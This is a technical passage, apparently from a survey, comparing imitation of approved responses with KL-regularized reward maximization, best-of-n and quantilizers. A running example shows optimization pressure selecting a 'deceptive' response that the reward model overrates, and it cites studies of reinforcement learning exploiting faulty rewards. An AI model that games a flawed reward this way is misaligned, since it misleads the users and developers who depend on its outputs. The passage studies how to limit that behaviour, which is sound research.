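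Pukdee and colleagues explain such differences by the size of the reward gaps and by a measure they call connectivity, which is high when the training comparisons determine the score differences needed for the test. In their simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. In the test on real datasets, another reward model supplied the correct answers, so the percentages measure agreement with that model rather than with people. The test responses also came from an existing dataset, and responses that a language model finds when optimizing for a high score may be much harder to judge.

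The developer can also choose how hard to optimize. In the example with learned approval, optimizing harder by lowering beta from 0.2 to 0.05 raises true approval from 0.85 to 0.90, though a much smaller beta would let the error in the deceptive response's score dominate. Imitation offers this control only if the developer makes the filter stricter or applies it repeatedly.

### How much reward a given KL divergence allows

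The reward-KL frontier is the curve showing the highest average reward a model could achieve at each KL divergence from the reference model. Every point on it is a KL-regularized optimum for some beta, because a model with the same KL divergence and a higher reward would have a higher J.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the gain at each point exactly. They average the formula for r(y) above over p*, then over the reference model, and subtract. The term with Z cancels, which leaves

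gain in average reward = beta × [KL(p* ‖ p_ref) + KL(p_ref ‖ p*)].

In the example with learned approval, the gain is 0.05 × (0.71 + 1.99), or 0.135. Most of the 1.99 comes from nearly eliminating the bad response.

The result requires exact optimization but no assumption about the shape of the reward's distribution. Earlier work had found that the gain grows roughly with the square root of KL(p* ‖ p_ref), which is a special case of the new formula. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, both KL divergences equal s² / (2 × beta²), and the gain is exactly s × √(2 × KL). Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their result disproves the earlier finding, but this case shows that it does not do so in general.

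In the example, imitation is almost on the frontier. The distribution p+ is only 0.066 nats from the reference model, and its average learned approval is 0.830, while the most that any distribution could achieve at that distance is 0.831. Maximizing the reward achieves higher learned approval because it moves more than ten times as far from the reference model.

A developer can estimate the frontier before any training. The gain in any score equals the covariance, across the reference model's responses, between that score and the weight exp(r(y) / beta) / Z. Samples from the reference model are enough to estimate this covariance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 per prompt usually suffice, though small values of beta require more. An estimate from n samples can only reweight those n responses, so the estimated KL divergence cannot exceed ln n, which is 9.2 nats for 10,000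 samples.

They compared trained models against this limit on summarizing Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model, and on answering harmful prompts safely, using a seven-billion-parameter model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and tuned the settings of both. On the safety task, the limit was a gain of 2.76. Best-of-n, which involves no training, gained 2.72, while the best GRPO run gained 2.12 and the best PPO run 2.08. On summarization, best-of-n also came close to the limit, and the trained models fell well below it.

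This agrees with Zhang and Ranganath's finding that reinforcement learning falls short of its target because the optimization is hard. Developers therefore get less from training today than the formula for p* implies. The gains are also measured in the reward model's units, so people may or may not prefer a model on the frontier.

### How many comparisons greedy methods need

A greedy method fits a reward to the comparisons so far, treats it as correct, and computes the KL-regularized optimum. Other methods adjust the scores for uncertainty, raising them to encourage exploration or lowering them to avoid responses with little data. Theorists had expected to need these adjustments, which take a lot of computation.

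Wu and colleagues prove that greedy methods can work without them. With a fixed set of comparisons, the number needed to come within e of the best penalized reward grows in proportion to 1/e. If the developer collects new comparisons in each round, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with the logarithm of T. The proofs assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward is among a finite set of candidates. A fixed dataset must also cover the responses the reference model gives.

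The key step in the proofs is showing that the KL penalty keeps every possible optimum within a factor of exp(1 / beta) of the reference model, so data from the reference model always has some relevance. That factor is very large when beta is small. For a fixed dataset under Bradley-Terry, the bound on the number of comparisons includes the factor (6 / beta) × exp(2 / beta + 1), which is about 120 when beta is 1 and about 8 × 10^19 when beta is 0.05. Wu and colleagues tested only a beta of 1, in simulations with six possible responses. Greedy sampling did about as well as the methods that encourage exploration, with a slightly larger total shortfall.

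Kang asks how soon the fitted reward ranks the best response first, which is an easier question. By this measure, the expected error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. When each round adds new data, the total error stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. The reward model can identify the best response long before the trained model has the right probabilities for all the others.

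The theorem needs stronger assumptions. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, the fit must be exact, and under every candidate reward, the best response must score higher than all others by at least a fixed margin. This last assumption is hard to believe for language, where a trivial rewording of the best answer should score almost the same. Kang replies that people cannot reliably distinguish responses with nearly equal rewards. That is a good reason not to care which of them the model chooses, but the theorem still doesn't cover such cases.

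Kang's simulation also had six responses, and Kang searched for a problem in which the best one always led by at least 0.2. The error was close to zero well before 100 rounds. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fit the decline in error better than a 1/n curve, explaining 88% of the variation against 66%. Language models can give vastly more responses, and many of the important ones are rare. In the five-response example, only about one comparison in 5,000 would include the deceptive response, so correcting its score would take thousands of comparisons, however fast the error eventually declined.

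Both papers assume that labelers' choices reveal the reward the developer wants to maximize. Their results show that comparisons can be an efficient way to learn such a reward, but they don't show that the assumption is true.

### Preferences that do not fit Bradley-Terry

No single score can fully capture cyclic preferences like those in the previous section. *Mind the Gap* (2026) accepts this and proposes training methods with guarantees for cases where Bradley-Terry is wrong. Such cycles do occur, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites studies of inconsistent human judgments going back to 1969. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, such as accuracy in one and tone in another. Labelers also differ from each other, and pairwise comparisons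 alone cannot reveal which groups of labelers exist.

Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when they contain no cycles. The model implies that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly as they hold either of those preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for consistency of this kind in language models' preferences and found significant violations in every combination of model and dataset, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. These results matter where developers use language models as labelers, but they are not evidence about people.

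Pukdee and colleagues prove that even when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the version of the model whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. They confirmed this with artificial preferences that didn't fit. After 131,072 comparisons, the scores were close to the theoretical ones, but the predicted choice probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for preferences that fit. Because the KL divergence is averaged over the pairs labelers saw, a different selection of pairs can produce a different reward from the same people.

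Much of the case for maximizing a reward survives this objection. The derivation of p* and the formula for the frontier hold for any score. Maximization without a penalty only requires the score to rank the correct response first, and best-of-n only requires it to rank the drawn responses correctly. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends this to the KL-regularized optimum by replacing each response's score with the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. Any two reward models that rank responses identically then give the same optimum, so the sizes of the gaps between scores no longer matter. *InfAlign* proves that this is the best reward for raising the win rate against the reference model under a KL penalty, and in its experiments this reward matched or beat standard methods on that measure.

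Preferences don't even need to form a consistent ranking if the developer estimates the win probability w(y) directly from comparisons. The win rate of a model q against the reference model is the average of w(y) over q's responses, so w is a valid reward whether or not preferences contain cycles. The greedy results also have versions that don't assume Bradley-Terry. In these, two copies of the model compete for the labeler's preference, each with a KL penalty, and the target is the game's equilibrium. This equilibrium has the same exponential form as p*, with each response's reward equal to its chance of beating a response from the equilibrium model. Kang's version covers only finite sets of responses and candidate preferences.

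Interpreting a score gap as the log-odds of a choice depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Everything that relies on the exact size of the gaps also depends on it, including the standard p* at a given beta, the justification for DPO, and Kang's main theorems.

A ranking based on wins ignores how much better the winner is. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on evaluating robots, compares a control program that always earns a reward of 0.85 with one that earns 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The second wins 70% of their contests, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks it higher even with unlimited data, although its average reward is lower, at 0.7. Similarly, a response that most labelers slightly prefer would outrank one that a minority need badly. Approval labels have this problem too, since a thumbs-up counts the same however much the response helped.

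## Optimizing by a limited amount: best-of-n and quantilizers

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves from the reference model on average, but it barely limits how much more likely any single response can become. With rewards between 0 and 1 and beta at 0.05, a response could in principle become 485 million times as likely. A third position is to use the inferred reward to choose among responses, but to cap how much more likely any of them can become. Imitation already has such a cap, 1 / P(+), but that one depends on how often labelers approve, while the developer sets this one.

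### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few percent of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, instead of taking the action with the highest expected utility. For a language model, the base distribution is the reference model, and responses are ranked by the inferred reward.

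A quantilizer with fraction q ranks responses by inferred reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total reference probability reaches q. Each response it keeps gets probability Q(y) = p_ref(y) / q, and all others get zero. If including the last response in full would push the total past q, that response gets only the remaining probability. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that q = 1 gives the reference distribution itself, and that as q approaches zero the quantilizer always picks the highest-scoring response that the reference distribution can produce.

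The guarantee follows from the fact that Q(y) is never more than p_ref(y) / q. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all responses gives

sum of Q(y) × c(y) ≤ (1/q) × sum of p_ref(y) × c(y).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference model's, and the developer doesn't need to know what the cost is. No other rule with the same guarantee earns a higher average reward. The guarantee must hold even when one response has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, so no response y can have a probability above p_ref(y) / q. Under that cap, a rule maximizes average reward by giving the highest-reward responses as much probability as the cap allows. Requiring only a good score would not bound the expected cost, since a model that always gave the deceptive response would meet that requirement.

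A quantilizer also imitates approved responses, if "approved" means "in the top fraction q". Then a(y) is 1 for responses above the cutoff, 0 for those below it, and between 0 and 1 for those on it. P(+) equals q, and the formula for p+ becomes the formula for Q. So developers who fine-tune on the top few percent of sampled responses, as ranked by a reward model, are training toward a quantilizer.

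Ties matter when a verifier supplies the scores, because all correct answers then score the same. Carey's definition orders tied responses arbitrarily, which could keep some correct answers and drop others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead divides the probability among tied responses in proportion to the base distribution. With that rule, the quantilizer equals p+ for any q up to the approval rate.

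These are the results for the five-response example, ranked by learned approval:

| q | Good | Excellent | Deceptive | Learned approval | True approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.9% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.925 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.950 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.955 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.999 | 0.05 |

At q = 0.1, the model gives the good and excellent responses about equally often, and true approval is well above imitation's 0.83. At q = 0.0001, the model gives only the deceptive response.

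### Best-of-n

*Best-of-n* draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest inferred reward. It can only return a response it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a response y at least once is at most n × p_ref(y). Best-of-n therefore has a cap of n, and the quantilizer's guarantee holds with n in place of 1/q. Choosing at random among the k best of m draws has a cap of m/k, so choosing among the ten best of 1,000 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

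In the example, best-of-n with n at 10, 100 and 1,000 gives the same true approval as the first three rows of the table. With n at 10,000, its true approval is 0.38, which is higher than the quantilizer's because 37% of the time none of the draws is the deceptive response.

If labelers always choose the better of two responses, training on the winners moves a model toward the best-of-2 distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n beats the reference model at most n / (n + 1) of the time. This limit is two-thirds for n = 2, the same limit on imitating winners discussed earlier, and 91% for n = 10.

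The KL divergence from the reference model also has a simple limit. Give each response a rank u, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If every response is rare, the ranks of random responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks is below u with probability u^n, so its density is n × u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). For the highest of n ranks, the average of ln u is −1/n, so

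KL(best-of-n ‖ p_ref) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

Many papers treated this formula as exact for any model, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better response almost every time, so the divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest response. If no response is likelier than one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats at n = 100, so the formula is reliable for long texts but not for one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to infinite sets of responses and to rewards with ties. The paper also shows that the reverse divergence,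 of the original model from best-of-n, is at most n − 1 − ln n. That bound is 94 nats at n = 100, because best-of-n almost never returns low-ranked responses.

### How close best-of-n comes to the KL-regularized optimum

When each response has a low probability, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by n × u^(n−1), which equals n × exp((n − 1) × ln u). This has the form of the KL-regularized optimum, with ln u as the reward and a beta of 1 / (n − 1). Best-of-n is therefore exactly optimal for ln u, and close to optimal for the original reward if that reward rises roughly linearly with ln u.

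Yang and colleagues prove a result that sounds more general. If n is set to e^D, where D is the KL divergence allowed to the optimum, then the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by the length of the text, goes to zero as the text gets longer. The proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, and neither is true of real language models. Their simulations are more encouraging, since the divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for random distributions over more than 1,000 responses and any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten responses, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

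Mroueh gives a bound for finite n that needs only a bounded reward, but it can be far too loose to use. With rewards that span a range of 1, beta at 0.05, and the KL divergence of the earlier example, the upper bound on the divergence is billions of nats. The best evidence for real models is still the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, in which best-of-n nearly reached the reward-KL frontier.

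Two distributions can be almost equally good by this measure and still give a rare error very different probabilities. In the five-response example, best-of-10 is 1.22 nats from the reference model and has an average learned approval of 0.917. The KL-regularized optimum at the same distance averages 0.918, but it makes the deceptive response about 40 times as likely as the reference model does, while best-of-10 makes it 10 times as likely. If the reward model had given that response a score of 10 instead of 0.999, the optimum at the same beta would produce it nearly every time. Best-of-10 would not change, because the response already ranked first.

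### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee limits expected harm to a multiple of the reference model's, so it is only as good as that model. If one in 1,000 of the model's responses does serious harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do serious harm one time in ten. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the base distribution. Taylor suggested using a distribution of human actions, and a reference model trained on internet text is less reassuring.

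The developer also has to choose q without knowing the reward model's errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, restates the guarantee in terms of those errors. If the inferred reward overestimates true quality by c on average under the base distribution, it overestimates the quantilizer's responses by at most c/q. In the five-response example, c is 0.0001 × 0.949, or about 0.000095, so the limit is 0.095 at q = 0.001 and 0.949 at q = 0.0001. The gaps between learned and true approval in the table equal these limits because the only overestimated response ranks highest.

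Here c must include only overestimates. Suppose a reward model scores half of all responses 0.4 too high and the other half 0.4 too low. Its average error is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the overrated half. Carey proves that if true quality can exceed the score by any amount, a small average error gives no guarantee for a quantilizer with q below 1, and only imitating the base distribution is safe.

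*Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate c, and objects that adjusting q can seem to improve performance until it fails, possibly suddenly. The table shows such a failure, with learned approval rising at every step, including the one where true approval falls from 0.86 to 0.05. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes quantilizing agents whose observed rewards may be wrong, but it takes the threshold as given and leaves open how an agent could set it for itself.

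Labels can help the developer choose q. If 2,000 labeled samples from the reference model contain no serious error, the developer can be 95% confident that such errors occur less than once in about 670 responses. An error in approval cannot exceed 1, so c is at most 0.0015 if the other scores are accurate. To keep the overestimate below 0.01, q must then be at least 0.15. In the example, this gives a true approval of 0.92, compared with 0.95 at the best possible q. Safely reducing q by a factor of ten would take ten times as many labels.

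Another option is to change the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that best-of-n fails when the reward model is a poor approximation, and assumes the errors occur only on features outside the reward model's training data. It proposes pessimism, which means lowering a response's score when that score is less trustworthy. This could remove the deceptive response from the top of the ranking, but only if the method identifies it as unfamiliar.

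### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers would have "a significant performance cost" because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and that they are unlikely to be a cost-effective safety measure.

The cap limits good responses as much as bad ones. If the reference model solves a problem with probability s, a quantilizer solves it with probability at most s/q. With the cautious q of 0.15, a quantilizer solves a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 tries less than 1% of the time. Best-of-1,000 would solve it 63% of the time if the reward model ranked correct solutions highest, but would need 1,000 samples for each answer. Neither method is likely to solve a problem that the reference model solves once in a million tries. A developer can use the improved model as the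 new reference model, but the caps multiply, as with repeated filtering, so two rounds at q = 0.1 can make any response, good or bad, up to 100 times as likely.

On ordinary prompts, the drawback may be small. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n offers very good tradeoffs between win rate and KL divergence with n below 1,000, though they measure win rate with the same reward used to choose the responses. Quantilizers are also more practical for language models than for the agents Taylor had in mind. Anyone who can sample from a language model and score the samples can build one, although GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

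How much performance an agent loses by optimizing less also depends on how well unlimited optimization would perform. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that maximize a reward specified with limited information. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than existing policies unless the amount of information is astronomical. But for any amount of information, some imperfect reward exists that improves on existing policies if the agent stays close enough to them. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. If that model is right, unlimited optimization has no performance advantage over limited optimization. The theorem does not show that a typical reward model is good enough to produce this improvement, or how close to existing policies the agent must stay.

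DeepMind's paper doesn't measure what is lost by limiting optimization, and says that most methods for doing so are untested in frontier systems. Carey tested quantilizers on three small control tasks, each with a reward that differed from the real goal. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. Carey trained networks to imitate the top fraction of human attempts, ranked by the faulty reward, and compared them with networks that imitated all the attempts and with reinforcement learning.

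Reinforcement learning exploited the faulty reward in all three tasks, and the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in every task. They beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, where q = 0.01 was substantially better, and did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Lack of data may partly explain the worse results, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

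## How far the two targets are the same distribution

Imitation and reward maximization both start from the reference model and multiply the probability of each response by a factor. The factor is a(y) / P(+) for the approved-response distribution p+ and exp(r(y) / beta) / Z for the KL-regularized optimum p*. If the reward is ln a(y) and beta is 1, the two targets are the same distribution, because exp(r(y) / beta) equals a(y) and Z, the sum of p_ref(y) × a(y), equals P(+). *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives this equality for written feedback, where a(y) is the chance that a response receives a particular positive comment.

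Conversely, for any reward with a highest value r_max, the optimum p* is the approved-response distribution of some possible labeler, though usually not of the real labelers. This labeler approves response y with probability exp((r(y) − r_max) / beta), which always lies between 0 and 1. Filtering the reference model's responses by this labeler's approval gives exactly p*.

In the five-response example, the developer used learned approval as the reward, with beta at 0.05. The matching imaginary labeler approves the deceptive response every time, the excellent one 38% of the time, the good one 14% and the plain one 2%. This labeler approves only 6.5% of the reference model's responses, so imitation could make a response up to 15 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The deceptive response reached that maximum at the optimum.

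### Training as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learning in general. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y) / beta) is the evidence from the reward, and p* is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too complex to compute.

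With beta at 1, the penalized reward of a model q is ln Z − KL(q ‖ p*), by the earlier derivation of p*. If exp(r(y)) is the probability that response y is acceptable, then Z is P(+), the probability that the reference model gives an acceptable response, and p* is the posterior p+. The penalized reward therefore can't exceed ln P(+), and raising it brings q closer to p+. In the five-response example, with ln a(y) as the reward, the reference model has a penalized reward of −0.393. The maximum is ln P(+), or −0.271, and only p+ reaches it.

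Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works because it matches a distribution, and that reward maximization is incidental. They argue that maximizing reward without a KL penalty ruins a model's variety and fluency, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. The first claim has weakened since 2022. Dymetman notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some developers of reasoning models now advocate dropping the penalty. The argument is also no reason to prefer one target distribution over another.

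The Bayesian reading needs a reward with an upper limit, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Korbak assumes in his thesis that the reward is never positive, which a developer can arrange by subtracting the maximum reward from every reward. The optimum needs only a finite Z, which is guaranteed when there are finitely many possible responses, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

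However, an upper limit is not enough to make the probability meaningful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares two rewards for generated camera images. Maximizing a reward of 1 for images that contain a cat and 0 for the rest amounts to conditioning on the image containing a cat. Rewarding images for how beautiful raters find them doesn't correspond to a clear condition, because the model could learn to produce images that are beautiful, that suit these raters' tastes, or that score well for some other reason. The paper suggests asking people how likely it is that a response has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward.

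With ln a(y) as the reward, the optimum is proportional to p_ref(y) × a(y)^(1/beta), which is the distribution of responses that 1/beta independent labelers would all approve. That means two labelers if beta is 1/2 and 20 if beta is 0.05. Real labelers share blind spots, and a reward model provides only one estimate, so a small beta treats the evidence as much stronger than it is.

Uncertainty about the reward also changes the target. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the Bayesian reading replaces the reward with beta × ln(average of exp(r / beta)), which is never below the average reward. If one response has a certain reward of 0.9 and another is equally likely to have a reward of 0.8 or 1, the target with beta at 0.05 favors the uncertain response by a factor of 3.8. With ln a(y) as the reward and beta at 1, exp(r / beta) is the approval probability, so the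 target depends only on the average of that probability and uncertainty gives a response no advantage.

All of this concerns the target, and a trained model may behave differently. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a model that predicts text under some condition, rather than an agent that pursues reward. They consider this plausible but uncertain. Trained models often settle on a single kind of high-reward response when the posterior would include others, which is some evidence against the hypothesis.

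### Three rewards from the same approvals

Developers rarely use ln a(y) as the reward. A developer with approval labels could use the approval probability directly, its logarithm, or its log-odds, ln(a(y) / (1 − a(y))). Up to a constant, the log-odds are what a Bradley-Terry model learns from random pairs of approved and rejected responses. These are the optima for the five-response example, with learned approvals and beta at 1:

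| Response | Reference model | Approval as reward | Log approval as reward (p+) | Log-odds as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 61% | 63% | 42% |
| Good | 25% | 28% | 30% | 39% |
| Excellent | 5% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 17% |
| Bad | 10% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Deceptive | 0.01% | 0.012% | 0.013% | 1.7% |
| True approval | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

All three rewards rank the responses in the same order, so best-of-n would give the same results with any of them. With a KL penalty, they give three different targets. Approval probabilities differ by at most 1, so at this beta they can shift the odds between two responses by at most a factor of 2.7, and the bad response is still fairly common. Log-odds, which have no upper limit, make the excellent response more than three times as common, but they also make the deceptive one 175 times as common.

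With beta at 0.05, the first two rewards give nearly the same result, a true approval of about 0.90, because ln a(y) is close to a(y) − 1 when approval is high. With log-odds as the reward, the model would give the deceptive response almost every time.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) object to raw Bradley-Terry scores because they can strongly favor one response over another that people find almost as good. Suppose people prefer one response to some reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference response is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two, yet with beta at 1, raw scores shift the odds toward the second by a factor of 10. The logarithm of the preference probability shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.01.

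A developer can't convert a Bradley-Terry score directly into a log probability of approval, because comparisons leave an additive constant undetermined for each prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference response for each prompt and count a response as good if people would prefer it to the reference. Their reward is the log of the probability that a response is good. It is −3.05 for a response that scores 3 below the reference, −0.69 for one that scores the same, −0.05 for one that scores 3 above, and −0.002 for one that scores 6 above. The same gain in score therefore raises the reward much more for a poor response than for an excellent one.

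The reference response sets the standard for approval, so it is part of the target. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile score among responses sampled from the starting model.

Log probabilities also make it easier to combine goals. If judgments of a response's helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, adding their log probabilities gives the log probability that the response is good on both measures. For example, a response with a 90% chance of being good on each measure has the same total raw Bradley-Terry score as one with a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. But the first has an 81% chance of being good on both and the second has a 45% chance, so the log-probability reward favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. When Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for both goals,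 an evaluator model not used in training rated the results of the log-probability reward higher at every KL divergence.

### When answers are simply right or wrong

With a verifier, the log approval of a wrong answer is minus infinity. No training program can use that value, so developers give a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

Without a KL penalty, this reward does not determine a single target distribution. Any model that is always right earns an average reward of 1, whether it gives every correct answer in its original proportion or repeats only one of them. Luo and colleagues point out that p+ is one of infinitely many optima.

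Adding a KL penalty selects one distribution. At any beta, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1 / beta). If s is the share of correct answers at the optimum, then

s / (1 − s) = P(+) / (1 − P(+)) × exp(1 / beta).

The optimum p* changes only the share of probability on correct answers. Correct answers keep their original proportions to each other, as do wrong answers. This makes p* a mixture of p+, with weight s, and the original distribution of wrong answers, with weight 1 − s. As beta goes to zero, s goes to 1 and p* approaches p+.

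Dymetman proves that this convergence holds in only one direction of KL divergence. KL(p+ ‖ p*) equals ln(1 / s), where s is the share of p*'s answers that are correct. It is 0.105 nats when s is 90% and 0.010 when s is 99%, and it approaches zero as s approaches 100%. KL(p* ‖ p+) is infinite at every positive beta, because p* assigns some probability to wrong answers and p+ assigns them none.

Ordinary language models give every possible text some probability, so KL(q ‖ p+) is infinite for them too, and reinforcement learning cannot use it as a loss. Dymetman calls this a structural impossibility. The divergence is a poor guide to behavior, though, because it is infinite even for a model that is wrong once in a billion answers, and nobody could tell that model from p+ by reading answers from both. A developer who wants to approach p+ by reinforcement learning can choose a small beta and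 aim for p*.

When beta is small, however, a slight advantage in correctness can outweigh a large loss of variety. Among models that are always right, p+ scores higher than any other model q by only beta × KL(q ‖ p+), which approaches zero as beta does. In an example from Dymetman with three correct answers and two wrong ones, one candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. The second candidate scores higher when beta is below about 0.064. This matters when a network cannot represent p+.

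Rearranging the formula for s gives the beta that a developer needs to reach a chosen share of correct answers:

beta = 1 / [ln(s / (1 − s)) + ln((1 − P(+)) / P(+))].

The KL divergence from the reference model is then

KL(p* ‖ p_ref) = s × ln(s / P(+)) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s) / (1 − P(+))),

which rises to ln(1 / P(+)) as s approaches 1. Suppose the developer wants 90% of answers to be correct. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, both logarithms in the formula for beta are ln 9, or 2.197, so beta is 1 / 4.394, or about 0.23. If the reference model is right half the time, the second logarithm is zero and beta is about 0.45.

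| Reference model's share correct | Beta for 90% correct | KL cost of 90% correct | KL cost of p+ | Share correct with beta at 0.455 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 nats | 4.61 nats | 8% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 nats | 2.30 nats | 50% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.37 nats | 0.69 nats | 90% |

Dymetman concludes that developers should choose the share of correct answers they want and compute beta from it, since the same beta produces different shares for different reference models. The last column shows that this problem also arises within a single training run. Because prompts differ in difficulty, the target distribution for a fixed beta has 90% correct answers on one prompt and 8% on another, while p+ has 100% on both. Choosing beta separately for each prompt would fix this, but the developer would first have to estimate how often the reference model answers each prompt correctly.

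### What still separates the two views

Each target can be written in the other's form, so the disagreement is over how to set the reward's scale and beta. Reward maximizers have to choose both, though only the ratio r(y) / beta affects the target. Imitation fixes both, because approval probabilities have a natural scale and Bayes' rule sets beta to 1. That is an advantage only if a single approval is strong enough evidence of quality.

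Some training methods change the scale without the developer choosing it. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation among the current model's answers to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, this is equivalent to multiplying beta by the square root of s × (1 − s), where s is the current share of correct answers. This halves beta when the model is right half the time and divides it by about ten when the model is right 1% or 99% of the time.

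Each round of GRPO therefore has a different target. Suppose the reference model is right 10% of the time and beta is 1. If each round reaches its optimum, the share of correct answers goes to 76%, then 53%, then 45%, where it stays. Without the division by the standard deviation, the share would be 23%. Mroueh proves that the share GRPO converges to is always higher than the reference model's. His analysis leaves out clipping, which developers commonly use to limit the size of updates.

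Developers can also choose the direction of fit. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that a developer can sample responses from the reference model, weight each by exp(r(y) / beta), and fine-tune on the result. This is ordinary supervised training, but it fits the reward maximizer's target by forward KL. In experiments with Qwen3 models, this method performed about as well as standard ones. Methods with equally detailed feedback made nearly the same updates when the samples covered good responses well, but different updates otherwise.

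A developer could also use reinforcement learning to fit p+ by reverse KL, but would need to know ln a(y) for every response the model tries. Luo and colleagues chose forward KL because people can supply comments on a response but not the exact probability of those comments. Their method puts each comment in the prompt and trains the model to produce the response that received it. Users then ask for a response that would earn praise. The model learns from criticism too. Its accuracy on a set of math problems was 69% when the researchers asked for good work and 17% when they asked for incoherent work.

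The last choice is whether the reference model stays fixed. If a developer trains to the optimum k times with the same reward, each time making the result the new reference model, the final target is the same as for a single round from the original reference model with beta / k. Korbak recommends using today's posterior as tomorrow's prior, which is correct when each stage brings new evidence about what people want, but reusing the same judgments counts the same evidence more than once. In Mroueh's analysis, GRPO with a KL penalty avoids this because the penalty always measures divergence from the original model, even as the model that generates the answers changes.

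Luo and colleagues tested both arrangements on Qwen2.5-7B, with another language model writing the comments. Training on the original model's responses raised average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, while filtered fine-tuning reached 30.4%. They then had the model generate new responses in each round, conditioned on praise, and trained it on fresh comments. Accuracy rose to 38.7%, close to GRPO's 38.4%. In this experiment, learning from the changing model's own responses mattered far more than whether the method used a reward.

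The changing model also created a feedback loop. When some of the praise was for being concise, the model wrote shorter responses, received more of that praise, and shortened them again. Average length kept falling and training became unstable until the researchers removed comments about length.

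## Which target keeps answers varied

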